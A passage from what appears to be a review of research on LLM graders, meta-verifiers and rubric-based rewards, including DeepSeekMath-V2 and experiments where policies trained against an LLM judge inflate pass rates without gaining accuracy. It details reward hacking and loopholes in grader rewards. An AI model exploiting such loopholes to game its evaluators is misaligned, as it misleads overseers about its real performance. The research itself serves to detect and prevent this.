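Removing wrong opinions was also unreliable. Doctoral students checked 50 papers and found that 81% of the decisions on disputes between reviewers were right, but only 67% of those on disputes between reviewers and authors. For rejected papers, only 50% of the decisions on disputes with authors were right, about what guessing would achieve. A negative meta-review may give the reasons for rejection without addressing whether a particular objection was valid. The researchers marked opinions as wrong because of disputes with authors in 37% of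 reviews, so the errors could affect much of the reference set.

The models received only the text of each paper, yet all of them occasionally commented on figures they had not seen, a finding that doesn't depend on the human opinions. This happened less than once per 20 papers, and some of the comments may have been reasonable inferences from captions. But this is only one easily recognised kind of invention, so the total rate of invention could be much higher.

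*HalluPeer* (2026) makes other kinds of invention easier to study by planting false claims in reviews of computer-science papers, so researchers know which claims a detector should find. But they warn that planted errors may differ from the subtler ones in real reviews. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses a more direct method, having 45 scientists judge individual criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals for correctness, significance and supporting evidence. This takes more expert time, but a criticism can count as correct even if no other reviewer raised it.

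### Requirements nobody asked for

A grader can also describe the work accurately but wrongly fault it for not meeting a requirement the task never set. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call such requirements "phantom criteria" in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They encountered the problem at Microsoft while building a grader for agents that carry out tasks on websites.

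In one task, an agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, a ticketing site, and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early model-written rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. Under an improved rubric without these requirements, it earned 5 out of 6 and passed. The agent had left out the links, so a meta-verifier that checked only whether the omissions existed would have approved the original verdict. To catch the error, it would also have needed to compare the rubric with the user's request.

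Rosset and colleagues found other faults in model-written rubrics. Some penalised one mistake several times, for example by deducting points for choosing the wrong neighbourhood and again for searching for hotels there. When a model wrote the rubric and scored the work in a single call, it tended to invent criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. The researchers now have a model write the rubric from the task alone. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions, so an agent doesn't lose points for failing to report the price of a flight that doesn't exist.

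Over 32 rounds of development, the grader's agreement with human labels rose from a kappa near zero to about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain to better rubrics, but call this estimate anecdotal.

*RubricBench* (2026) tests the effect of rubrics more directly by replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones. This improved graders' accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading. Model-written rubrics also left out important requirements, and the best method for generating them recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria. In one example, the user asked for something infeasible, and the human rubric required the answer to say so. The model-written rubric checked for particular software libraries instead, and the grader accepted a misleading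 answer.

*RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models often write criteria found in none of the human rubrics. It calls these criteria "hallucinated", but some may be sensible additions that people didn't think of. Rosset and colleagues' phantom criteria are easier to identify because anyone can compare them with the user's request.

### When people read the grader's reasons

Rosset and colleagues also tested how the grader's reasons affected human judgements. Outside annotators watched recordings of 106 tasks and judged whether the agent had succeeded. They then saw the grader's verdict and reasons and could change their minds. They changed 34 judgements, about one in six, and 33 of these changes brought them into agreement with the grader. In 31 cases they changed their judgement from success to failure.

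Some of these changes were clearly corrections. In one case, an agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met a user's conditions. An annotator accepted the agent's choice, but changed that judgment after reading the grader's explanation, which cited a cheaper one in the same search results. But the study did not include false reasons, so it can't show how often the annotators would have accepted a persuasive mistake.

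The study's main claim, that the grader agrees with people as well as they agree with one another, rests on labels that the annotators gave after reading the grader's reasons. With those labels, the grader's kappa was 0.58, similar to the 0.53 between annotators. With the labels they gave before reading them, the grader's kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators.

On a separate set of 140 recordings labelled by the researchers' own experts, the grader reached a kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.44 and 0.31 for two older graders. It accepted 1% of failed attempts but rejected 32% of successful ones. The researchers had used this set to develop the grader, so these results may also be optimistic. A fairer test would use new recordings and collect the human labels before anyone sees the grader's reasons.

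## Training a grader to cite only real faults

Audits catch invented faults only after a grader has been trained. DeepSeek instead made the grader's reward depend on whether the faults it cited were real. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs and grades them without reference solutions. The paper is the fullest published account of a meta-verifier.

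### The loophole in rewarding only the score

DeepSeek's grader reads a problem and a proof, summarises any faults, and gives one of three scores. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, sound logic with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fatal error or critical gap gets 0. For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. The first version of the grader's reward was:

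reward = format × (1 − |grader's score − expert's score|)

Format is 1 if the reply contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

This formula does not depend on which faults the grader cites. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because its fourth step divides by a quantity that could be zero. A grader that also gives 0, but objects to a sound second step, earns the full reward of 1. With only three possible scores, a grader can often match the expert just by recognising that a proof looks weak.

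Current models often reject an invalid proof without correctly identifying what is wrong with it. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in 888 university-level proofs written by models, then tested 11 graders on them. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts' notes. The average drop across all the graders was 12.3 percentage points. This includes both reviews that missed the decisive error and reviews that invented one.

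### What the meta-verifier checks

The meta-verifier receives the problem, the proof and the grader's review. It doesn't have to solve the problem or grade the proof. Its instructions are to check that the proof contains what the review describes, that each cited fault is real, and that the score follows from the faults. It then rates the review:

- **0** if every cited fault is invalid.
- **0.5** if only some of the faults are valid. A review whose faults are all valid also gets 0.5 if it misstates something else or if its score doesn't fit them.
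- **1** in all other cases.

Experts rated a set of the grader's reviews by these rules, and reinforcement learning trained the meta-verifier to reproduce their ratings. Shao and colleagues then added the rating to the grader's reward:

reward = format × score match × meta-verifier's rating

The table compares the two rewards for some typical reviews.

| Expert's score | Grader's score | Faults cited | First reward | With meta-verifier |
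|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | one real | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | one real, one invented | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | one invented | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | one invented | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | one invented | 0.5 | 0 |

(The rewards follow by arithmetic from the published formulas, for correctly formatted reviews and a meta-verifier that makes no mistakes.)

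Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score can no longer make up for an invented fault. But under the meta-verifier's rules, a review that finds no faults counts as reasonable even when the proof has obvious errors. Only the score match penalises a missed fault, and the penalty is small when the fault is minor. If a proof deserves 0.5, a grader that misses every fault gets a reward of 0.5, while one that gives the correct score but invents the reason gets nothing. A grader that suspects a minor flaw but can't find it therefore gets a higher reward by passing the proof than by inventing a fault.

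### Rewarding the proof writer for accurate self-assessment

The researchers next used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one reply tended to call it correct, even when the separate grader easily found errors. They therefore required the writer to follow each proof with a review in the grader's format, and rewarded both parts:

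reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

self-assessment = (1 − |writer's own score − grader's score|) × meta-verification rating

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scores itself 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| 1 | scores itself 0.5, citing an invented fault | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| 0.5 | scores itself 0.5, citing the real fault | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
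| 0.5 | scores itself 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | scores itself 0, citing the real fault | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | scores itself 0, citing an invented fault | 0 |
| 0 | scores itself 1 | 0 |

The weights reward a failed proof more when the writer labels it as failed than when it labels it as correct, but they reward a partly correct proof more still, even if the writer assesses it badly. The writer therefore gains nothing by producing bad proofs that are easy to criticise.

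Self-assessment also gives GRPO a training signal on problems the writer can't yet solve. If four attempts all fail but the writer flags the error in one, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so that attempt gets as large an advantage as the only correct proof in a group would.

The reward depends on the grader's assessment of the proof, and that assessment may be wrong. If the grader passes a flawed proof and the writer claims success, the writer earns the full reward of 1. Training therefore teaches the writer to predict the grader's assessment, which makes the writer honest only to the extent that the grader is right.

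Self-assessment may not be essential. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied DeepSeek's rewards for a system at Nvidia, but set the weight on the proof to 1 and the weight on self-assessment to 0. Their system still earned a gold-medal score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. They did not report a comparison with the original weights. *QED-Nano* (2026) started from a small model that had learned from DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs and trained it further with rubric-based rewards from another small model, gpt-oss-20b.

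### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the writer improves, its errors become subtler and expert labels become more expensive. Shao and colleagues developed a procedure that labels new proofs with the grader and the meta-verifier:

1. The grader writes several independent reviews of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each review that reports faults several times. The review counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm its findings.
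3. The procedure looks at the reviews that gave the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no review contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

The last outcome covers mixed evidence. For example, one review might give a proof 0 for an invented error while several others give it 0.5 for a real gap. The lowest score is then unsupported, but the proof still has a real gap.

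The procedure relies on faults being easier to check than to find. To find a fault, the grader has to examine every step without knowing whether the proof has one. Once the grader has cited a step and explained what is wrong with it, the meta-verifier only has to check that step. Shao and colleagues also found that models need fewer training examples to learn to check faults than to find them. Checking is no easier when the grader reports no faults, because the meta-verifier then has to grade the whole proof again.

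*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to marks from 0 to 7. A model first writes a justification for each possible mark. The same model then repeatedly rates how fair the justifications are, and an algorithm assigns more ratings to marks that look promising or uncertain. This method's agreement with experts, measured by a weighted kappa, was 26.4% higher than that of ProofGrader, an earlier method. The result supports DeepSeek's claim only indirectly, because the method also uses more computation on each proof.

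DeepSeek uses repeated reviews to catch faults that a single review might miss. Suppose a proof has one real flaw, each of eight reviews has a 20% chance of finding it, and two valid reviews must report it for the proof to be labelled as flawed. If the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, the proof has about a one-in-two chance of being labelled correctly. There is about a one-in-three chance that only one review finds the flaw, in which case the proof is discarded or goes to an expert, and about a one-in-six chance that every review misses it and the proof is labelled as perfect. With 64 reviews, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is less than one in a million.

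That calculation assumes that the reviews' errors are independent. If the grader never detects a certain kind of flaw, all 64 reviews will miss it. A proof with that flaw then enters the training data with a label of 1, and the next version of the grader learns to accept the flaw.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but give no rate of agreement.

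### Did the grader's reviews improve?

After the researchers added the meta-verifier's ratings to the grader's reward, the average rating of the grader's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside from training. However, the meta-verifier also produced these ratings, so a grader that had learned to exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes would show the same improvement. Experts could have provided an independent check by rating reviews from before and after training without knowing which were which.

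The grader's scores were as accurate as before, so it can't have earned its higher ratings simply by reporting no faults and passing every proof. But it could still have become more cautious, citing one obvious fault in a bad proof and leaving out others that were real but harder to defend.

Checking the reasons did not make the verdicts more accurate, whereas the Qwen team's hybrid reward improved both reasons and verdicts. This may be because the Qwen team compared the reasons with a list of experts' points, so a grader lost reward for missing one, while DeepSeek's rating never penalises a missed fault.

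### Contest results and who scored them

DeepSeek's own grader scored some of the proof writer's results, and human experts scored others.

| Test | Scored by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese high-school contest | DeepSeek's grader | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO | DeepSeek's grader | scores rose as the writer revised its proofs |
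| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | DeepSeek's experts | ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the easier half, competitive on the harder half |
| 2025 IMO | experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad | experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates | experts | 118 of 120 points (the best human score was 90) |

The first two results are weak evidence because DeepSeek had trained its proof-writing model to score well with earlier versions of this grader, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training. DeepSeek's model may have written better proofs, or only proofs that suited the grader.

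The expert-scored results are stronger, and they show that training with this grader produced many correct proofs. The contest results also involved repeated reviewing. The system kept a pool of proofs for each problem and revised the best ones until one passed all 64 reviews or 16 rounds had passed. Every problem that the experts considered fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 reviews. On the others, the system usually identified real faults in its own work. But the three contests had only 24 problems, too few to show how often a wrong proof would pass every review.

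In November 2025 these scores were notable for a model that anyone could download. They are now mainly of historical interest, because Nvidia's open system has earned gold under the IMO's official graders.

### Testing the reward against expert notes

Kong and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test of DeepSeek's reward. They trained a 35-billion-parameter grader, Intern-S2-Preview, first with a reward for correct verdicts only and then with a reward that also covered its reasons. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, theirs could see an expert's analysis of each proof, including which step contained the first fatal error, so it could penalise a review for missing that error. Comparing a review with an expert's analysis is also much easier than judging the review without one, and their meta-verifier agreed with experts 96.7% of the time.

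The table shows the grader's performance after the researchers added each component, measured on 94 proofs kept out of its training. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
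| More expert labels on difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| More examples of correct proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Acceptance only if eight passes agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the grader's reasons raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected by 4.8 percentage points, without making it reject more valid ones. The gain is encouraging but small, only two or three proofs if about half of the 94 were invalid. Adding correct proofs to the training data improved the grader's overall performance far more.

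The last row tests repeated reviewing. Accepting a proof only if it passed all eight reviews raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs from 77% to 85%, so 15% still got through. If each review had an independent 77% chance of catching each invalid proof, fewer than one in 100,000 would have survived all eight. The grader evidently misses the same flaws repeatedly. False alarms also recur on the same proofs, so the share of valid proofs accepted fell by only two points.

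A grader can also cite a real fault but overstate its seriousness. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in the full benchmark, 94 of them because it treated things like conventional omissions or harmless notation as serious errors. To guard against this, DeepSeek's meta-verifier also checks that the cited faults justify the score.

### Multiplied and separate rewards

DeepSeek multiplies the parts of its reward, so a grader gets no credit for describing a fault well if its score is completely wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, argue that this slows learning. They trained graders to judge whether an image matches a description and, if it doesn't, to draw a box around the error. Under a multiplied reward, the grader learns where errors are only from the images it judges correctly. They prove that this makes the learning signal weaker and noisier, especially for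 graders whose verdicts are often wrong.

Their alternative trains the two tasks separately. It uses all the images to train the grader's verdicts, and a second copy of the faulty images to train only its ability to locate the errors. The differences in accuracy were small on a benchmark of image judgements. One grader rose from 65.0% to 66.1% with the multiplied reward and to 66.8% with separate rewards, while a second rose from 65.4% to 67.1% and 68.0%, respectively.

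The result is compatible with the Qwen team's finding that a model rewarded only for its reasons gave verdicts that contradicted them, because Zhang and colleagues kept rewarding verdicts. With the second copy of each image, they asked the model only for a location, so it gave no verdict that the location could contradict. Separate rewards may be harder to use for written reviews, where the verdict is supposed to follow from the reasons.

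### Covering the points that people made

Expert criticism is scarce outside mathematics too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train graders that compare two answers, using 60,000 pairs of which only 12,000 come with written human critiques. For each pair, one model lists the key points that a good critique should cover, having learned to do so from the human critiques. A second model compares the grader's critique with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The critique's quality is:

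quality = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

With four key points, a critique that covers two, omits one and misstates one scores 4 / (4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57. Omitting the misstated point would raise the score to 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, so leaving a point out scores higher than misstating it.

The formula counts only points on the list, so a critique that covers two of the four points and adds three invented faults on other matters still scores 0.67. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has the opposite weakness, because it would catch the invented faults but miss the omitted points. A grader trained with both checks would have less room to exploit either.

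A wrong verdict earns 0, however good the critique is. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a bonus for the critique's quality, so a grader can still be rewarded for a correct verdict even if its critique is worthless. Critiques matter most when all of a grader's attempts at a pair reach the correct verdict, because the 1 then cancels out within the group and only the differences in quality affect learning.

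The table compares two versions of a 12-billion-parameter grader on human-preference data, with GPT-5.5 judging its critiques.

| Measure | With quality bonus | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts with unreliable critiques | 17.1% | 25.8% |
| Overlap with human critiques (F1, out of 100) | 19.4 | 15.0 |

The bonus helped, but even the better critiques had little in common with the human ones. Some of the difference may be valid points that people didn't mention, as with the other measures based on reference lists.

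Li and colleagues also used their graders to train another model and tested it on IFEval, a set of instructions, such as word limits, that a program can check. The model scored 84.8% before this training, 87.1% after training with the EnGRICH grader, and 83.7% after training with a grader trained only on verdicts. This is useful evidence because no language model did the final scoring.

*Critique-RL* (2025) tests another indirect way to reward criticism, based on whether a model's answer improves when the model revises it. This reward was not enough. Some critics became too conservative and encouraged the model to keep wrong answers, while others became too aggressive and caused it to spoil correct ones. The paper proposes training the critic first to tell right answers from wrong ones, and then to give helpful advice.

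### Vetting new criteria

A meta-verifier can also check the rubric instead of the review. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to answer open-ended questions and to write new grading criteria based on differences among its answers. Such a model could easily invent requirements that nobody asked for, so a frozen copy of the model from before training vets each proposal. The copy rejects criteria that are factually wrong, impossible to measure, redundant or trivial, or that demand a particular length or format unrelated to the question. The share of proposals that pass is part of the model's reward.

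Three annotators checked the criteria that had accumulated for 20 medical questions. They judged 8 of 157 criteria (5.1%) invalid when the meta-verifier was used, compared with 75 of 192 (39.1%) when it was not. An 8-billion-parameter model trained without the meta-verifier scored 47.8 on a Chinese medical benchmark, lower than its 49.3 before training. When trained with the meta-verifier, the model scored 53.8.

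A frozen meta-verifier can't become more lenient during training, but it also can't adapt to new kinds of bad criteria. The share of invalid criteria rose steadily over four passes through the training data, from 1.1% (2 criteria) to 5.1% (8 criteria). The model may have been learning to get past the meta-verifier, but the share also rose without one, and the counts are small. The meta-verifier agreed with the annotators on 78.5% of its decisions, which leaves many mistakes for a model to exploit in longer training.

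### Who checks the meta-verifier?

A meta-verifier is itself a grader, so it could need its own checker, which could need another. In DeepSeek's design, for example, the meta-verifier explains what is wrong with a review before rating it, but its training rewarded only following the format and matching the expert's rating. It can therefore earn full reward for a correct rating backed by an invented objection, the same loophole that the first grader had.

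The loophole does less damage at the second level, because the grader learns only from the meta-verifier's rating, not its explanation. The meta-verifier also has a narrower task than the grader, since it judges only whether particular objections to a proof are sound, not whether the whole proof is. Both are good reasons to expect the meta-verifier to make fewer errors, but they don't make its errors independent of those at the other levels. By the end of DeepSeek's training, a single model wrote the proofs and reviewed them, so a gap in its knowledge could affect both tasks.

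In practice, developers stop adding levels when they reach something they trust more than another model. Kong and colleagues use an expert's notes on each proof, and Zhang and colleagues use a rule that measures how far the grader's box overlaps with the correct one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the rule trained graders as well as a model that compared written explanations did, and it took about a thousandth of the time to compute. Persuasive wording can't raise the score a rule gives, though a box in the right place doesn't prove that the grader understood the error. Mathematicians can also translate a proof into a formal language and have a program such as Lean check every step, but there is no equivalent for essays or medical advice.

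Experts make grading mistakes too. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts mark the 48 resulting solutions on a scale of 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. They still agreed with each other more (weighted kappa of 0.76) than any of the 20 models agreed with the expert marks.

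Official graders at the 2026 IMO, who had no part in building Nvidia's system, gave it 30 points out of 42. The system's own graders estimated about 32, and a separate jury of models, run after the contest, came to about the same figure. The whole difference came from two proofs, which the official graders gave one point each and the models gave about 4 of 14 points in total. The models scored the other four problems correctly. The error was small, but the jury repeated it, and only the human graders exposed it. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a "shared blind spot" in model-based grading.

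## Experiments that optimise answers against a judge of correctness

We know that Nvidia's graders overrated the two proofs only because people graded them as well. An experiment can include such a check by using problems whose answers the researchers know but hide from the grader. A model attempts the problems, the grader scores its answers, and a training method or search favours those that score well. The researchers then use the known answers to check whether higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct.

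### Rising pass rates and flat accuracy

Zhou published a detailed experiment of this kind in July 2026. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, answered questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and also graded its own answers. Training had two rounds, each with three steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. As the grader, the model read each problem and answer, including a short trace of the working, and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more was a pass.
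3. Zhou paired an answer that passed with one that failed on the same problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs, then made answers like the passing one more likely.

The grader had sensible instructions to be strict, solve the problem independently and ignore any instructions inside the answer. Zhou tested the results on 1,319 other problems, using a program to compare each final answer with the known one.

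On average over three runs, the grader's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20. The model had learned to write wrong answers that the grader accepted.

A control experiment that rewarded true correctness instead of the grader's approval showed that the grader, not DPO, caused the inflated pass rate. It also showed that a better reward would not have made this model much better at mathematics. Flat accuracy is therefore a sign of gaming only when the pass rate is rising.

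Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both model and grader. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no significant change in accuracy, and the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The answers also became longer. The other two runs showed no inflation, so a developer who tried this training only once might miss the problem.

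The same thing can happen without training. In best-of-N search, a model writes many candidate answers and the grader picks the one it scores highest. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and grade them itself. With one program per problem, the pass rate according to the model's own grading was 20 percentage points above the share that passed hidden tests. When the grader chose from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, but the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

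The gap also depended on how Zhou worded the grader's instructions. On the same programs, the pass rate Llama 3.1 8B gave to those it rated highest was 0.11 too low with a strict prompt and 0.72 too high with a lenient one.

### How large the gap can grow

The formula for a reported pass rate, which adds the right answers a grader accepts to the wrong ones it misses, also limits how far gaming can go. Subtracting true accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

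gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

The second term can only reduce the gap, and the false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap is at most 1 − accuracy, the policy's error rate. A grader can overrate a policy only by accepting its wrong answers. If a policy is right 20% of the time, the grader can overrate it by at most 80 percentage points.

Qwen3-4B came close to this limit, with a final gap of 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74 out of a possible 0.80. The grader must therefore have accepted at least 92% of the wrong answers after training, compared with at least 65% before.

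The table shows Zhou's results from training four sizes of Qwen3 in the same way and testing them on 128 problems. The last column follows from the accuracy after training.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 4 billion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
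| 8 billion | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 14 billion | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Larger models were not much safer. The 14-billion-parameter model had the smallest gap, but mainly because it made fewer mistakes. The bound also implies that the danger is greatest on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where developers most want training to help.

These accuracies are low because Zhou suppressed the models' reasoning by making each policy reply at once in a fixed format with its answer and a short trace. When Zhou allowed normal reasoning, the gap was only about 0.09. Current models are also much stronger and solve nearly all grade-school problems, so the jump from 0.72 to 0.94 shows what can happen when a policy is usually wrong, not what usually happens in training. The coding experiment is better evidence that the problem extends beyond this setup, because the model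 could reason at length and the gap still reached 0.59.

### Panels of graders

Training Qwen3-4B against one grader produced answers that graders not used in the training also accepted. To check whether the model had merely found a quirk in its own grading, Zhou gave the trained model's answers to three graders, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On 255 problems, all three accepted the new answer when they had not all accepted the old one. On 117 of those, none of the three had accepted the old answer.

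A panel of three graders, which accepted an answer only when all three did, accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% across three runs. In the 55% run, the strictest grader accepted 57% on its own, so the other two barely helped. If the graders' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%. The panel's J, its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, fell from 0.31 to 0.09, which left it little better than guessing. A larger Qwen grader, with 14 billion parameters, accepted 77% of the wrong answers that training had produced.

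Using the panel as the reward didn't help either. The policy learned to satisfy all three graders, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter grader, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Training a Qwen policy against a Llama grader alone still left a large gap of about 0.40, compared with 0.74.

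Zhou explains these failures with a simple model in which graders are more likely to accept answers that look more plausible. All the graders find the same answers plausible, but their errors on any given answer are independent. If three graders each have a 50% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, all three accept it only 12.5% of the time, so the panel looks strict. But optimisation searches for more plausible answers. Once it finds wrong answers that each grader accepts 95% of the time, all three graders accept 86% of them.

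Majority votes and averages can't do better on such answers than requiring unanimity, because any rule that passes an answer when every grader approves is at least as lenient. Adding more graders of the same kind makes the search harder, but the panel's chance of accepting an answer still approaches 1 as each grader's chance does.

The argument depends on the graders judging plausibility in the same way. Adding a grader that checks something else, for example by running the program or solving the problem, improves a panel more than adding another that judges plausibility as the others do.

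The panel was more useful on code. Before any optimisation, three graders individually accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of one model's wrong programs, and they unanimously accepted 16%. That is lower than the best single grader's 26%, but 2.4 times the rate expected if the graders' errors were independent.

### Answering before judging

When told to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer if in doubt, the grader, Qwen3-4B, still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then tried commit-first judging, in which the grader must write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and accept the policy's answer only if the two match. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the grader could still see the policy's answer throughout.

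It works because the grader can no longer accept an answer just because the working looks convincing. To accept a wrong answer, it must have reached the same wrong answer itself. If the policy's answer doesn't influence the grader's, this gives another bound:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − grader's own accuracy

As the grader, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most 7% if it solved them independently of the answers it was grading. The observed rate of 1.2% is even lower because the grader's wrong answers usually differed from the wrong answers it was grading. With the recomputing prompt, the rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the grader's calculation depended heavily on the answer it was shown.

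The 1.2% comes from a test on 128 problems, but Zhou found about the same rate on all 1,319 problems when the grader solved each one without seeing the policy's answer at all. That grader also accepted 97% of the right answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved similarly, and its J rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

Zhou then switched the training reward to the version that hides the policy's answer. Across three runs, the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With the ordinary grader as the reward, the false-positive rate on the same problems had risen from 65% to 89%. The new reward prevented gaming, but the model's accuracy in mathematics again stayed flat.

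Zheng and colleagues had used much the same idea in 2023, giving GPT-4 its own solution as a reference. Zhou also shows that the protection holds when answers are optimised against the judge.

However, the GSM8K test was unusually favourable to the method. The policy could not reason and got 20% of the problems right, while the same model got 93% right as the grader. The grader could therefore solve nearly all the problems the policy got wrong. The method may also have benefited from more computation. In the repeat with Gemma, the grader that solved the problem could write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary grader could write only 256.

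Coding was a harder test. Committing first reduced the best-of-16 gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter grader, and a 14-billion-parameter grader did no better. For the 1.7-billion-parameter grader, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64. Programs are also harder to match than numbers, because two correct programs can look quite different.

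### Default settings in evaluation software

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, looked for this method in 27 default grading templates and documented examples from eight widely used evaluation frameworks, including DeepEval, LangChain and MLflow. Three were for subjective tasks, where a grader has no single answer to commit to. None of the other 24 used commit-first judging.

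Nine of the 24 prompts had the grader work through the problem step by step with the answer already visible, similar to the recomputing prompt that failed in Zhou's test. All nine derive from a single prompt, which Gozel traced by a typing error that developers had copied with it.

Thirteen of the 24 default templates gave the grader a reference answer. They still count as unprotected in the census because the grader makes the only judgement and could ignore the reference. But commit-first judging, in which the grader works out its own answer first, is a substitute for a reference, and a correct reference is better. These thirteen are therefore probably less exposed to gaming than a count of "none of 24" suggests. Developers also edit default templates, so the census does not show how many working systems lack protection.

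### A bug that the grader praised

Gozel then tested one of these default graders, DeepEval's G-Eval, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the grading model and the settings its documentation recommends. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks. In each of 12 rounds it wrote eight programs, and the two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next round. Half of each program's score came from tests the search could use and half from the grader. Held-out tests, whose results never reached the search, checked whether each program was correct.

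Gozel counted a program as fooling the evaluation if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the held-out tests. On one task, 90 of 96 programs fooled it in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second.

That task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The intervals include their endpoints, so (1, 2) and (2, 3) touch at 2 and should become (1, 3). The intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4) have a gap between them and should stay separate. The winning program merged an interval with the previous one under this condition:

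current_start <= last_end + 1

The program wrongly merged (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4) because its condition, that 3 is at most 2 + 1, was met. Without the "+ 1", it would have kept them apart. The scored tests included (1, 2) and (2, 3), which both versions merge correctly, but no case where the two versions give different results.

The grader gave the program full marks. It quoted the faulty condition, noted that this condition would merge (1, 2) with (3, 4), and wrote that the program "correctly handles touching intervals". It described the code accurately but misinterpreted the task, so checking that the quoted line existed would not have exposed the error.

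The search found this bug with little optimisation. A gap between score and correctness appeared in the first round, and all but six programs in the first run and three in the second fooled the evaluation. The gap therefore came more from the grader and the program writer misreading the same instruction, which selection then preserved, than from tricks that evolved slowly.

Gozel repeated the runs with commit-first judging. The grader wrote its own solution once, before scoring began, and compared every program with it. None of the 96 programs in either run fooled the evaluation, and the final programs were fully correct.

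### When the grader's own answer is wrong

Commit-first judging made results worse on another task, parsing written durations. The table compares the two tasks. The last two columns show how often each model solved the task when Gozel asked it three times.

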